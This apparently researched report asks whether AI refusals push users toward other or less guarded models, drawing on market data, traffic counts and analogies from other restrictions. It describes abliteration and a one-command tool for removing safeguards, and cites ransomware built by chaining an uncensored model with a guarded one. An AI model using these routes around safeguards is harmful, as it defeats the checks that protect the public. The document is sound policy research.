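This move to a less guarded model did not obviously make anyone less safe. Hugging Face ran a compressed copy of the standard GLM-5.2 rather than a version with its safeguards removed. It used the model to repair the damage from an attack, and for that job the model was also more private than the more guarded one.

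### Who gains when the best models are strict

Kireyev and Vitorino treat displacement as a question about markets. They use data from LMArena, formerly called Chatbot Arena, to estimate how users decide whether to send a risky prompt and which AI model they prefer. They fit a discrete choice model, which assumes that people pick the option they value most, and infer from many choices how much weight people give each feature. The London School of Economics, which lists the paper, has made only the abstract public, and it gives the direction of the results but not their size.

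A textbook version of such a model, which may differ from theirs, shows the mechanism. If model *j* has quality *q*ⱼ and refuses a given kind of prompt with probability *r*ⱼ, and *c* measures how much users dislike refusals, then

share of model j = exp(qⱼ − c·rⱼ) ÷ Σₖ exp(qₖ − c·rₖ)

where the sum runs over all the models on offer. Take an invented market with one proprietary model of quality 2, one open model of quality 1, and *c* = 3. Neither refuses safe prompts, so the proprietary model wins 73% of them. It refuses half of the risky prompts, while the open model refuses a tenth. For risky prompts, the proprietary model's value falls to 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 and the open model's to 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, which leaves the better model with only 45%.

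Suppose one prompt in five is risky. Economists often measure concentration by adding up the squares of the market shares, so a monopoly scores 1.

| Refusal rules | Proprietary share, safe prompts | Proprietary share, risky prompts | Overall share | Concentration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proprietary model stricter | 73% | 45% | 67% | 0.56 |
| Same rules for both | 73% | 73% | 73% | 0.61 |

Kireyev and Vitorino also find that the strictness of proprietary models leaves room for weaker open-source models to compete for risky prompts, which makes the market less concentrated. If a law required all models to follow the same moderation policy, the proprietary ones could gain share. They also describe an "efficient frontier" of policies that balance safety against concentration, since a regulator may have to accept a more concentrated market to improve safety.

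In the invented market, a uniform rule has the same effect on market shares whether it is strict or lax, because users have no reason to prefer either model when both refuse at the same rate. But a strict rule can still deter use. If both models refuse half of the risky prompts, some people will stop sending them, so it matters that Kireyev and Vitorino also model whether people send risky prompts at all.

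Their result implies that some people would take a weaker answer over a refusal from a better model. But choosing the other answer takes no effort, as with the votes Pasch analysed, so the data probably overstate how many people would switch services after a refusal.

The estimates also describe competition among models that companies and laboratories offer through one website. A uniform rule could bind those suppliers, but not people who had already downloaded and altered copies of open models. If ordinary open models became as strict as proprietary ones, some users who had relied on them for risky prompts might turn to the altered copies. The rule would then increase market concentration and improve safety less than regulators might have expected.

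### What the rise of Chinese models shows

OpenRouter lets developers send requests to models from many companies. It publishes how many tokens, the word fragments used to measure text, each model handles. According to CNBC figures reported by Quartz (2026), American companies on the platform sent more than 30% of their tokens to Chinese models every week from 8 February 2026 to early July, peaking at 46%. The share was 4.5% in the first half of 2025.

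eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* (2026) cites a higher Bloomberg figure of roughly 60% for July and an estimate of 63% for the first week of that month. The counts may differ because the reports define American companies or Chinese models differently, or use different weeks. All of them show the share rising severalfold within a year.

Price explains the rise better than refusals do, so the rise is not strong evidence of displacement. OpenRouter analyst Justin Summerville told CNBC that Chinese open models cost 60% to 90% less than the leading American ones. In a passage quoted by Human Progress, CNBC cites a narrowing quality gap and rising prices at American laboratories. The timing also fits poorly with the most restrictive safeguards being the cause, since the share passed 30% four months before Anthropic released Fable 5.

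Michigan Public's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models* (2026) describes Lindy, a startup that had been spending more on Anthropic's models than on its payroll and moved all of its traffic to DeepSeek-V4. Its head, Crivello, called this "a very, very simple business decision" because the Chinese model was ten times cheaper. A company leaving because of refusals might have moved only the requests that Claude declined.

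Token counts also exaggerate how much work has moved. Suppose a firm sends 100 million tokens a month to Claude, then starts sending another 100 million to a Chinese model that is cheap enough to sort its old email, a job it had never given to AI. The Chinese share of its tokens rises from zero to 50%, although no work has moved away from Claude. Anthropic's share of OpenRouter's tokens was only about 12%, but its share of spending was roughly half, according to an analysis reported by Fortune (2026).

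OpenRouter's customers aren't typical either, because they have chosen a service that makes it easy to change models. Chinese models also don't necessarily have fewer safeguards. A model that will analyse attack code may still refuse a question about Chinese politics, so treating all use of Chinese models as a move to weaker safeguards could overstate or understate the real shift.

Cheap alternatives may lead more users to switch models after a refusal, even if refusals did nothing to make those alternatives popular. A firm that has already connected its software to GLM-5.2 to save money can send it a refused request in seconds, while a firm that uses only Claude has to set up a new supplier first. The traffic figures can't be used to test this because they don't record whether another model had just refused the same request.

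### Nineteen days without Fable 5

A sudden loss of access can show where users go when they have to leave a model. Fable 5 was unavailable from 12 June 2026, three days after its launch, until 1 July. Forlini reports that the US government used export controls to block it after learning of a way around its cybersecurity safeguards. Users lost access because of the government's order rather than a change in their own preferences, so the suspension looks like a natural experiment, an outside event that exposes people to a change much as a random trial would.

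It is weak evidence about refusals, though, because several other things changed in the same weeks. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in mid-June, and it spread quickly. Harpreet Arora of Vercel, which hosts web applications and gives developers access to AI models, said the model's daily tokens on Vercel's platform grew about 27-fold in its first full week and its customers about 80-fold. Some of those customers may have wanted a replacement for Fable 5, but a good, cheap new model would have attracted many developers anyway.

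The growth rates suggest many of these customers were only trying it out. If the number of customers grew 80-fold and token use grew 27-fold, average use per customer fell by about two-thirds. Companies moving their main work from Fable 5 would more likely have raised the average.

Fable 5 was also too new, and its share of use too small, for its absence to stand out. Three days of launch traffic are a poor baseline because people test a new model heavily at first, and few had built anything that depended on it. Even in late August, according to Nolan (2026), it made up only 6% of the tokens businesses bought from Anthropic and 11.4% of their spending on Anthropic's models.

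A rough calculation shows how small the effect would be. If Anthropic has 12% of OpenRouter's tokens and Fable 5 makes up 6% of those, the model accounts for

0.12 × 0.06 ≈ 0.7%

of the platform's traffic. The two percentages come from different groups of customers, so the result indicates only the order of magnitude. Had every one of those tokens gone to a Chinese model, the Chinese share would have risen by less than one percentage point.

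Ordinary changes from week to week are much larger. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* reports that Chinese models accounted for 111 trillion of the 210 trillion tokens OpenRouter handled worldwide in the week to 22 November, or 53%. Total traffic had grown by 8.2% since the week before, while Chinese traffic had shrunk by 6.7%. This implies that the Chinese share fell by about eight points in one week, from about 61%, without any comparable loss of access to explain it.

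Users who lost Fable 5 also had an obvious substitute with safeguards, Opus 4.8. It was still available from the same company through the same account, and it already answered many of the questions that Fable 5 did not. Customers who went back to it would not increase Chinese models' share of OpenRouter usage or the use of models with fewer safeguards.

Even perfect data on the suspension would show how users respond to losing a model, not how they respond to refusals. The suspension took Fable 5 away from everyone it covered, including programmers whose requests it had never flagged, and most of them had no reason to seek out a model that refuses less. Conlon and Mortimer found in car-market data that people who leave when a product vanishes can differ from those who leave when it gets slightly worse. The model's return doesn't isolate the effect of refusals either, because Anthropic tightened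 its cybersecurity classifier on the same day.

### Counting models with their safeguards removed

The least guarded models are open-weight ones that people have altered to refuse less. One common method, "abliteration", finds the pattern of internal activity that accompanies refusals and edits the model's parameters to suppress it. Another is to train the model further on examples in which it complies. The altered models usually carry labels such as "uncensored".

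Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, searched Hugging Face for such labels and found 8,608 repositories, or model pages, as of 9 September 2025. Together they had 43.1 million recorded downloads, not much more than the 38.4 million for a single ordinary model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

Download counts are a poor measure of how many people use a model. One person may download it again each time they start it on a new rented machine, while a company can download it once and serve thousands of customers. Hugging Face doesn't publish downloads per user, and counts were missing for about a tenth of the repositories. Sokhansanj's search terms included "roleplay", which could pick up models designed for fiction whose makers didn't set out to remove safeguards. Models from five accounts made up 61% of the recorded downloads, so a few automated users of popular files could shift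 the total considerably.

A newer count, in 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), found 3,471 original uncensored models on Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026. It also found 8,164 compressed copies, which other people had made so that the models would run on ordinary computers. This count and the earlier one used different search terms and periods, so the difference between them doesn't measure growth.

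Removing safeguards has become much easier. It used to require some knowledge of a model's inner workings, but Heretic, a free tool that came out in late 2025, does it with a single command. Producers released about 89 original uncensored models per month before Heretic appeared and about 338 per month afterwards.

10a Labs also found 1,643 projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, that use or recommend uncensored models. The number of new projects rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. Growth sped up around mid-2025, before Heretic, as Ollama, a program for running models at home, was maturing. Developers seem to have responded more to easy installation than to the supply of new models. 10a Labs didn't compare either trend with refusals by commercial chatbots, so refusals may also have contributed to the demand.

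The applications give some idea of what people want from these models. General chatbots make up 37%, while cybersecurity tools and document processing make up 16% each. 10a Labs classed 411 applications, or 25%, as explicitly malicious and the other 75% as ambiguous, meaning they could serve good or harmful ends. The ambiguous group could include both a security tester whom Claude had refused and a thief.

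The evidence for these shares is weak because GPT-5 sorted the projects and nobody checked its labels against human judgement. The shares also count projects, not how much people use them. The 1,643 projects had about 11,600 stars (GitHub's equivalent of a bookmark) in total, or about seven each. Many may have hardly any users, while one popular chatbot could have more than all the malicious tools combined.

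Using an uncensored model no longer takes any technical skill. About 110 of the projects mention Telegram, where a bot can give anyone access. Venice.ai sells uncensored models online, including one it commissioned from the creator of Dolphin, a popular uncensored family. It charges $0.20 per million input tokens for one of them, while Nolan puts Fable 5 at roughly $10 per million, so even someone who switches directly from Fable 5 to an uncensored model could be doing it to save money. Venice also sells mainstream models, including Claude and Gemini, so its customer numbers wouldn't measure displacement either.

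These counts show that a refused user who wants a less guarded model can find one in minutes. None of them shows what people did before arriving, so none can provide a diversion ratio.

### How much more the altered models answer

Sokhansanj also tested whether the labels were accurate. He gave unsafe prompts, on subjects such as election disinformation, violent crime and getting around regulations, to a selection of altered models and, for comparison, five ordinary ones. The altered models complied with 74.1% of the prompts and the ordinary ones with 18.8%. A language model graded the responses, counting vague answers as compliance and gibberish as refusal, so some of the altered models' compliant answers would have been of little use, and some of their refusals may have been malfunctions.

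There is less evidence from 2026. According to 10a Labs, Venice reports that the model it commissioned refuses only 2.2% of requests in a censorship test. Venice has a commercial interest in a low number, and its test used different prompts from Sokhansanj's study, so the figure doesn't show that altered models have become more compliant since that study.

A model can also be willing to answer a question but unable to answer it well. In Sokhansanj's tests, models with 14 billion parameters sometimes complied as often as models with 70 billion, but their answers may not have been as good. Of the altered models that 10a Labs catalogued, 41% had only 3 to 8 billion parameters, small enough to run on a laptop. Such a model may write a threatening letter as well as any other but be no help to a biologist with a hard question about protein design. She would lose more by switching to it than Hugging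 Face lost by switching to GLM-5.2, which reviewers had rated about equal to Opus 4.8.

People can get around refusals by combining models. Sokhansanj cites researchers who produced ransomware by having an uncensored model write a crude version and a more capable model with safeguards improve it. A legitimate user could likewise send only the refused step to a model with fewer safeguards.

Removing refusals can change other behaviour too. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) compared original and abliterated versions of models from Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen families on a task that involved betting on whether a value would rise or fall. The abliterated versions bet on a rise more often, by 12.2 percentage points for Gemma and 7.4 for Qwen, and used fewer words expressing uncertainty when they criticised their own reasoning. The experiment didn't cover medical questions. If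 the drop in expressed uncertainty carries over to them, a nurse who takes her question about a toxic dose to an abliterated model may get a more confident answer that is no more likely to be right.

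## How much displacement followed restrictions on other services?

When governments and companies restricted other services, anywhere from roughly an eighth to all of the lost use moved elsewhere. These figures don't carry over directly to chatbots, because most of the restrictions closed a whole service, while a refusal blocks a single request. They are more useful as evidence of what makes people switch to alternatives.

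### Italy's block of ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT on 1 April 2023 over privacy concerns and lifted the block late that month. Two economists used public GitHub activity records to study how programmers responded. They compared the change among Italian users with the change among users in nearby countries that still had ChatGPT, a method called difference-in-differences.

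Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, reported that Italian developers' output fell by around 50% in the first two business days and then recovered. Output here means the chance that a developer who listed an employer or other organisation published a release (a new version of some software) on a given day. That chance was normally about 2.4%, and the block lowered it by an estimated 1.2 percentage points. The sample contained only about 960 such Italians, so the fall amounts to roughly a dozen fewer developers publishing a release each day. The margin of error runs from a fall of about 10% to one of about 90%. Broader measures of activity showed no significant change, and neither did releases by developers who listed no organisation.

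*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), the paper that replaced it, has a different main finding. Kreitmeir and Raschky expanded the sample from about 8,000 users to more than 36,000, added Spain to the comparison countries, and counted a day as productive if the user did any of several things, such as saving new code or closing a reported problem. They also divided users by experience, measured by the age of their GitHub accounts. The chance of a productive day rose by about 10% among less experienced users in the first two business days. Experienced users' overall output did not change significantly, although over four days they became about a fifth less likely to close a reported problem.

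The results for releases, in an appendix to the new paper, are much weaker than the earlier ones, although the paper describes them as confirmation. Among experienced users, the estimated fall is 0.32 percentage points, about a quarter of the original figure, and the 95% interval just includes zero. The samples differ because the new paper doesn't separate users by affiliation, but the claim that the block halved Italian developers' output now has little support.

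Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that beginners did more without ChatGPT because its faulty code had been slowing them down. That may have been true of ChatGPT in early 2023, but it is weak evidence about the models of late 2026, which write most of the code at leading AI companies.

Both papers report the same evidence that Italians tried to get around the block. On its first working day, Google searches in Italy about virtual private networks (VPNs), which make users appear to be in another country, rose by 52 points on a scale where 100 marks the busiest day. They averaged about 21 points above the expected level that week. Use of Tor bridges, hard-to-detect entrances to a network that hides users' locations, rose by about 10%, but ordinary Tor use hardly changed.

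These people wanted to keep using ChatGPT, so their behaviour resembles rewording a refused request more than moving to another model. Neither paper counts the Italians who switched to another chatbot or gave up, and without those numbers nobody can calculate a diversion ratio for the block.

### Age checks on adult websites

Since 2023, about half of US states have required pornography sites to check that visitors are adults. Pornhub, the largest site, responded by blocking visitors from nearly all of these states. XVideos, a Czech competitor with a similar design, ignored the laws and remained available there.

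Lang, Listyg and colleagues (2026), in *Age Verification and Public Adaptation*, compared Google searches in states with and without such laws. They used synthetic control, which builds an artificial comparison state out of real ones. In its basic form, the researcher chooses weights *w* for the states without a law so that their combined searches follow the same path as the affected state's searches before the law. Afterwards,

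effect in week t = searches in the affected state − Σⱼ wⱼ × searches in state j

A mixture of states can match a state's history better than any single neighbour. For the main estimates, the team used a more flexible version of this method that handles many states adopting laws at different times.

Over the three months after an age-verification law took effect, searches for Pornhub were 51% lower than expected, while searches for XVideos were 48.1% higher and searches for VPNs 23.6% higher. The researchers had published their hypotheses and method in advance. *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* (2025), an earlier version of the study, also reported 3,200 estimates made with different reasonable choices of analysis, which were consistent with those hypotheses.

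The first two percentages have different bases, because Google reports searches for each term relative to that term's own peak. They therefore don't show that nearly everyone who left Pornhub went to XVideos. If Pornhub had started with 100 searches and XVideos with 50, Pornhub would have lost 51 and XVideos would have gained 24. Google also infers location from the IP address, so a Texan using a VPN may disappear from the Texas figures while still visiting Pornhub.

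Brown, Davis and Pope (2026), in *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?*, avoided both problems by using browsing records from about 550,000 phones and computers whose owners had agreed to be tracked. The records show minutes spent on each site, even if the user has a VPN. Of every 100 hours previously spent on the 25 leading adult sites, about 50 were on sites that never imposed restrictions. Of the rest, 30 stayed on the restricted sites, 10 moved to unrestricted ones, and 10 ended.

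More people got around the restriction than moved to a competitor, which researchers couldn't have learned from Google searches alone. Brown and colleagues inferred VPN use from the time people continued to spend on sites that should have been closed to them, rather than observing it directly. The records also omit private browsing and include only adults, so they can't be used to measure how well the laws kept out teenagers.

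People who did switch sites went almost entirely to XVideos and its sister site XNXX. The researchers found no meaningful shift to the more than 200,000 smaller sites in their data. Users apparently looked for a similar site they already knew and didn't need to search further.

### Banned communities

People who move to a new forum also lose the members who stay behind. *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues, 2020) follows two communities that Reddit had shut down or restricted: r/The_Donald, which supported Donald Trump, and r/Incels, for men who blamed their looks for their lack of partners. Leaders of both set up their own websites and urged members to move there.

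The researchers fitted one trend to the 120 days before Reddit acted and another to the 120 days after, leaving out the unstable weeks around the move. Daily posts fell by 55% for the Trump community and 73% for the incel community. Posts per remaining user rose, but the people who moved had already been the most active, so the rise doesn't show that the ban energised them. Among users the researchers matched by username, the typical migrant from r/The_Donald posted about 43% less after the move.

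A smaller community can still become more harmful. Among the Trump forum's posts about its main opponents, the share that a toxicity classifier flagged jumped by 0.9 percentage points, a 42% increase, before gradually declining. The incel forum showed no significant change.

Counting posts on one successor site misses members who went elsewhere or only read. A later study with the same lead author addressed this problem by using data from tracked phones and computers. It examined Parler, a social network popular with the far right, which was offline for about six weeks in early 2021 after Amazon stopped hosting it following the attack on the US Capitol. *Deplatforming did not decrease Parler users' activity on fringe social media* (Horta Ribeiro, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2023) compared Parler's users with similar people who used other fringe networks.

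On phones, the chance that a Parler user visited Parler on a given day fell by 17.6 percentage points, while the chance of visiting another fringe network rose by 15.9 points. On computers, the fall was 7.4 points and the rise was 10.9 points. Total use of fringe networks did not fall significantly in either group.

Parler's users had established alternatives, such as Gab and Rumble, while users displaced from Reddit had to build their own. The political crisis may also have made people unusually determined to keep reading. By contrast, banning individual influencers reduced total online attention to them, according to *Deplatforming Norm-Violating Influencers on Social Media Reduces Overall Online Attention Toward Them* (2024). Casual followers may not look for an influencer who no longer appears in their feed.

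### Painkillers and suicide prevention

Displacement can do serious harm even if only a minority of users switch. In 2010, the maker of OxyContin, a prescription opioid, replaced it with a version that was harder to abuse. The change happened everywhere at once, so *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes* (Alpert, Powell and Pacula, 2018) compared states with different earlier rates of OxyContin misuse. If the new pills led people to switch to heroin, heroin deaths should have risen most in states where misuse had been more common.

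Alpert and colleagues found this, and they attribute the heroin epidemic of those years largely to the reformulated pills. In a working version of the study, they found less evidence that total opioid deaths fell in the most affected states. *The Evolving Consequences of Oxycontin Reformulation on Drug Overdoses* (Powell and Pacula, 2020) reports that the reformulation also helped illegal drug markets grow and evolve over a longer period. Counting only the people who switched drugs in the first year would have missed that effect.

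Other researchers are less sure that the new pills caused the epidemic. *The effects of opioid policy changes on transitions from prescription opioids* cites evidence that people were already moving to heroin before 2010 and describes the research on cause as limited and mixed. Alpert herself cautioned in an American Economic Association article that the pills might still prevent harm later if fewer people start misusing them.

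If a share *d* of the lost use moves to something *k* times as dangerous, total harm rises whenever *d* × *k* is greater than 1. For example, if a fifth of a drug's users switch to one six times as deadly and the other four-fifths stop, *d* × *k* is 1.2 and deaths rise by 20%.

By contrast, restricting a common method of suicide led to only partial displacement. In 1963, household gas accounted for more than 40% of suicides in England and Wales. Suppliers gradually replaced it with a much less poisonous gas, and by 1975 such deaths had almost disappeared. The criminologists Ronald Clarke and Pat Mayhew reported in 1988 that total suicides fell from 5,714 to 3,693 a year over that period. If everyone had turned to another method, the total would not have fallen. Other influences on suicide also changed, so it is uncertain exactly how many people switched methods, but clearly many did not.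 One reason is that a suicidal crisis often passes, so an obstacle that only delays someone can save their life.

### What crime researchers measure

Criminologists have long asked whether preventing crime in one place displaces it to another. Guerette and Bowers reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that make a crime harder to commit in a particular place or situation. The evaluations contained 574 checks for effects elsewhere. Displacement appeared in 26% of them. In 27%, crime also fell in places or categories that the measure hadn't targeted, which criminologists call a diffusion of benefits.

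These percentages show how often displacement appeared, not how much crime moved. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A*, two reviewers recorded whether each check was "consistent with" either effect, and the figures are only a general guide. About half of the more than 200 evaluations didn't look for either effect. When displacement does occur, it tends to be smaller than the reduction in the targeted crime, according to a guide from the same center.

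To measure the size of displacement, criminologists use the weighted displacement quotient, which Bowers and Johnson introduced in 2003. It needs counts from before (0) and after (1) for a restricted place A, a nearby place B where the activity might go, and a control place C that the restriction doesn't affect:

quotient = (B₁/C₁ − B₀/C₀) ÷ (A₁/C₁ − A₀/C₀)

Dividing by C removes any general rise or fall. Suppose that use in the restricted place falls from 1,000 to 600, nearby use rises from 200 to 300, and the control stays at 10,000. Then

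quotient = (0.03 − 0.02) ÷ (0.06 − 0.10) = −0.25

A quarter of the fall in use was displaced. A quotient below −1 would mean that nearby use rose by more than use in the restricted place fell. When use in the restricted place has fallen, a positive quotient means that nearby use fell too.

The control can change the answer a lot. If it had grown from 10,000 to 12,000, we would expect use without the restriction to have reached 1,200 in the restricted place and 240 nearby. The loss would then be 600 and the gain only 60, so the quotient would be −0.10. Without the minus sign, this is the diversion ratio, calculated using the control to estimate what would have happened without the restriction.

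For legitimate chatbot use, a positive or negative quotient means nearly the opposite of what it usually does. The quotient is positive if one chatbot's refusal leads people to ask all chatbots fewer questions. In policing, that result would be a welcome diffusion of benefits, but for a nurse with a question about a drug dose, it means the chilling effect has spread to other chatbots.

The published estimates allow a rough comparison of several restrictions on this scale.

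| Restriction | What the figure counts | Share of the loss that moved |
|---|---|---|
| Household gas in England and Wales | Suicides | Roughly an eighth, if nothing else changed |
| r/Incels | Daily posts on the successor site | About 27% |
| r/The_Donald | Daily posts on the successor site | About 45% |
| Adult sites that restricted access | Minutes on the leading unrestricted sites | About 50% |
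| Parler, phones | Chance of visiting another fringe network that day | About 90% |
| Parler, computers | The same | All of it or more |

The rows use different units, so small differences between them are not meaningful. The adult-site figure also covers only the time people stopped spending on the restricted sites, which was about 41% of the original total. People continued to spend the other 59% or so there by getting around the restriction, so calculating displacement from the 41% alone would greatly underestimate how many people avoided the law.

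### What predicts displacement, and where AI models fall

Much of the variation in displacement fits three conditions: whether a close substitute exists, how hard it is to switch, and how strong and lasting the motive is. Brown and colleagues name close substitutes and easy ways around the restriction as features of their case. But the cases also differ in many other ways, and nobody has tested the three conditions against one another, so they are a reasonable but inexact guide.

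For most questions, a user refused by one chatbot can switch to another company's model of similar quality. The alternatives are worse when every leading provider refuses the same kind of request. Security staff can still use a strong open-weight model, as Hugging Face did, but a biologist may not find a capable model that will answer.

Switching chatbots is easier than switching services was in almost any of these cases. A new chatbot takes a minute to open and is often free. Unlike a forum, it works just as well if nobody else moves. Based on ease of switching alone, displacement should be greater than it was for Reddit's banned communities. Switching is harder for some users. A hospital may allow its staff to use only one approved system; similarly, many employers forbade the VPNs that Italians could use at home. Someone who has stored months of files and instructions with one provider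 also has more to rebuild.

Users differ most in how motivated they are to get an answer. An analyst responding to a cyberattack needs one that day and will probably keep looking. Someone idly curious about a poison in a detective novel may soon forget the question. The people who left Reddit for other sites were disproportionately its most active members. The same selection probably applies to AI refusals, so the people who switch models after a refusal would be a poor guide to everyone who was refused.

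These conditions suggest that refusals displace many determined users, mostly to other mainstream chatbots, and deter many casual ones. This is an inference from other fields, since nobody has measured the split among AI users. Some casual users may lose little, but others may not have realised that their question was important.

The adult-site results are somewhat reassuring about less guarded models, because users ignored obscure sites while a large, familiar one remained open. By analogy, a refused user would try Gemini or ChatGPT long before downloading a model with its safeguards removed. But if all the familiar chatbots refuse the same question, the OxyContin analogy becomes more relevant, because the only substitutes left may be riskier.

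Unlike all these restrictions, a refusal leaves the rest of the service available. Pornhub's visitors in Texas lost access to the whole site. If Claude declines a programmer's security question, she can still use it for everything else, so she has less reason to leave altogether.

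## How could the effects be measured properly?

No provider appears to have published a trial in which it relaxed its filter for a random half of its users and recorded what both halves did next. Even a perfect trial of this kind would not show where departing users went or which questions people had stopped asking, so researchers would need several study designs to detect all six of the nurse's possible responses.

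| Response | Design that could detect it | Key assumption | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up, retries or rewords | Relaxing a filter at random | Only chance separates the two groups | Too few users ever meet a refusal |
| The same, for borderline requests | Comparing requests just above and just below a classifier's threshold | Users can't steer requests to one side | The result holds only near the threshold |
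| Never asks | Comparing affected and unaffected fields before and after a policy change | The fields would otherwise have moved together | Something else happens in the same weeks |
| Moves to another provider, a less guarded model or a non-AI source | Browser or device panels | The people and devices recorded are typical | Too few people, and apps the software can't see |
| Never asks, or picks another provider | Choice experiments | People would do what they say | An imagined refusal costs nothing |

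Researchers have used all of these designs on related questions. Applying them to refusals is mostly still a proposal.

### Relaxing a filter at random

Technology companies often run A/B tests, in which two random groups of users get different versions of a product. Refusal policies are harder to test than most features because the provider would have to give one group answers that its policy forbids. As Kireyev points out, businesses that reach a model through an API can't adjust its refusals, and switching to another model also changes the quality, speed and cost.

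A provider could avoid most of the ethical difficulty by limiting the trial to requests in its safety margin, which the filter blocks even though they are probably benign. Half of the users would keep the usual filter, and the other half would get answers to these requests. Most of the people affected would have legitimate requests, so the trial would measure the effect on legitimate use, which matters most here. It would not measure the effect on people such as virologists whose ordinary work the policy blocks on purpose.

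The provider should randomly assign each user, rather than each request, to a stricter or looser filter. If it randomized each request, a refused user could resend the same words and get through, as some GPT-3.5-turbo users did. Users also wouldn't have the same filter for long enough to change their habits.

A study should also track whether people come back over the following weeks, since a nurse who got her answer is more likely to return with her next question than one who gave up. If the provider counts returns by account, it won't mistake a user who opens a new chat to try again for one who left.

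A trial like this doesn't have to be enormous if every participant experiences the change. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) compared two versions of a live chatbot for three weeks, with about 6,700 users on each, all of whom talked to their assigned version. With the new version, the share of users who returned the next day was 2.2 percentage points higher and the share who returned within a week was 2.6 points higher, both statistically significant differences. A trial of refusals may need more users, because most chatbot users never encounter one.

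### How many users a trial needs

Suppose that 60% of users return within a week after getting an answer and 57% return after a refusal. The number of users needed in each group is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two return rates. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. Here

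n = 7.84 × (0.2400 + 0.2451) ÷ 0.03² ≈ 4,200

That is enough only if everyone in the strict group gets a refusal. If 1% do, their 3-point fall lowers the whole group's return rate by 0.03 points. The required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the difference, so detecting a difference 100 times smaller takes 10,000 times as many people, or about 42 million per group.

The solution is to record who would have been flagged. The provider runs both filters on every request in both groups, applies only the filter assigned to that user, and logs each disagreement. The analysis can then leave out users for whom the filters never disagree, because they would have had the same experience in either group and only add noise to the comparison.

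| Share of users who meet a refusal | Per group, analysing everyone | Per group, with would-be flags recorded |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 420,000 | 42,000 |
| 1% | 42 million | 420,000 |
| 0.1% | 4.2 billion | 4.2 million |

In each row of the last column, the analysis uses only about 4,200 flagged users per group. The rest have to be enrolled because nobody knows in advance who will send a borderline request. *Zero to Hero* (Deng, Kanai and colleagues, 2021) gives the general rule that this kind of analysis multiplies the variance of the estimate by roughly the share of users affected. If 5% are affected, the variance falls about 20-fold.

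The shortcut works only if the group a person is in doesn't affect whether they enter the analysis, an assumption stated in *Network experimentation at scale* (2020). A looser filter could easily break this rule. Someone who gets an answer to one borderline question may ask five more, so the group with the looser filter would collect more flags. The provider can avoid the problem by counting each user from the first request on which the two filters would give different results, since both groups have had the same treatment until then. If the groups still contain clearly different numbers of flagged users, there is a fault in the logging or the assignment.

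Sometimes a provider can identify the affected people in only one group of an experiment. For example, if it invites a random half of its users to verify their profession in return for looser safeguards, it learns who accepts, but not who in the other half would have accepted. Deng and colleagues reweight the uninvited users to resemble the people who declined. The invitation should have no effect on people who decline it, so any remaining difference between these two sets of people is noise, which the analysis can subtract. In one real experiment, a version of this method cut the variance by a factor of 60.

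Recording which requests each filter would have flagged can't help measure the chilling effect, because a person who never asks never triggers either filter. This doesn't matter in a secret trial, since people who don't know that the filter has changed have no reason to start asking. Once a provider tells users about a change, it has to analyse everyone who might have heard, which again requires very large samples.

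### Requests near the threshold

If a classifier blocks requests that score above 0.80, a request scoring 0.79 gets an answer and one scoring 0.81 doesn't, though the two may hardly differ. Comparing what users do after requests just below and just above the threshold therefore approximates a randomized trial for those requests. This method is called regression discontinuity, and it doesn't require the provider to answer anything it would otherwise refuse.

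Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2022), in *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*, used this method on 412 million Facebook comments from the summer of 2022. A classifier scored comments for violence and incitement, and Facebook hid those above one threshold and deleted those above a higher one. The researchers took each user's first comment within 0.05 of a threshold and followed the user for up to 28 days. Users whose comments Facebook deleted broke the rules less often afterwards. They also commented less at first, but that effect faded. Hiding comments had little effect on how often users broke the rules or how much they commented.

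A provider would hope to see the same pattern after refusals, with fewer harmful requests and no lasting loss of ordinary use. But Facebook's result may not carry over, because many users refused by a chatbot have done nothing wrong, while the Facebook users had broken a rule and received a warning, and some received a one-day suspension.

In practice the threshold isn't perfectly sharp. Facebook sometimes removed comments below it after user reports, and a chatbot may itself decline a request that the classifier let through. The estimate allows for this:

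effect of a refusal = jump in the return rate ÷ jump in the refusal rate

If the refusal rate jumps from 10% to 90% at the threshold while the return rate falls from 60% to 57.6%, the estimated effect of a refusal on the return rate is −2.4 ÷ 0.8, or −3 percentage points. Detecting a 2.4-point drop instead of a 3-point drop raises the required sample from about 4,200 to about 6,600 on each side of the threshold. The actual requirement would be higher still, because the method has to estimate how return rates change with the score and gives most weight to requests very close to the threshold.

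The main danger is that users who reword a blocked request until it passes will cluster just below the threshold, and they are more persistent than the people who stay above it. Using only each user's first borderline request, as the Facebook study did, removes most of this problem. An unexplained surplus of requests just below the threshold would suggest that some of it remains.

The result also holds only at the threshold. This is a serious limitation for Facebook but less of one for Fable 5, because Anthropic's safety margin means that the people on both sides of its threshold are mostly legitimate users. But only the provider has the scores, so outsiders can't carry out this study alone.

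### Following people across providers

None of these methods shows where users go when they leave a product. To find out, researchers need to follow the same people across products. For *Beyond Search*, Gholami, Firullo and colleagues (2026) paid volunteers up to $245 to keep a browser extension installed for three months. The extension recorded the full content of the pages they visited, including chatbot conversations. The team could see when someone moved from Google to ChatGPT within a session, and could use the same records to look for a refusal from ChatGPT followed by a visit to Gemini or a drug guide.

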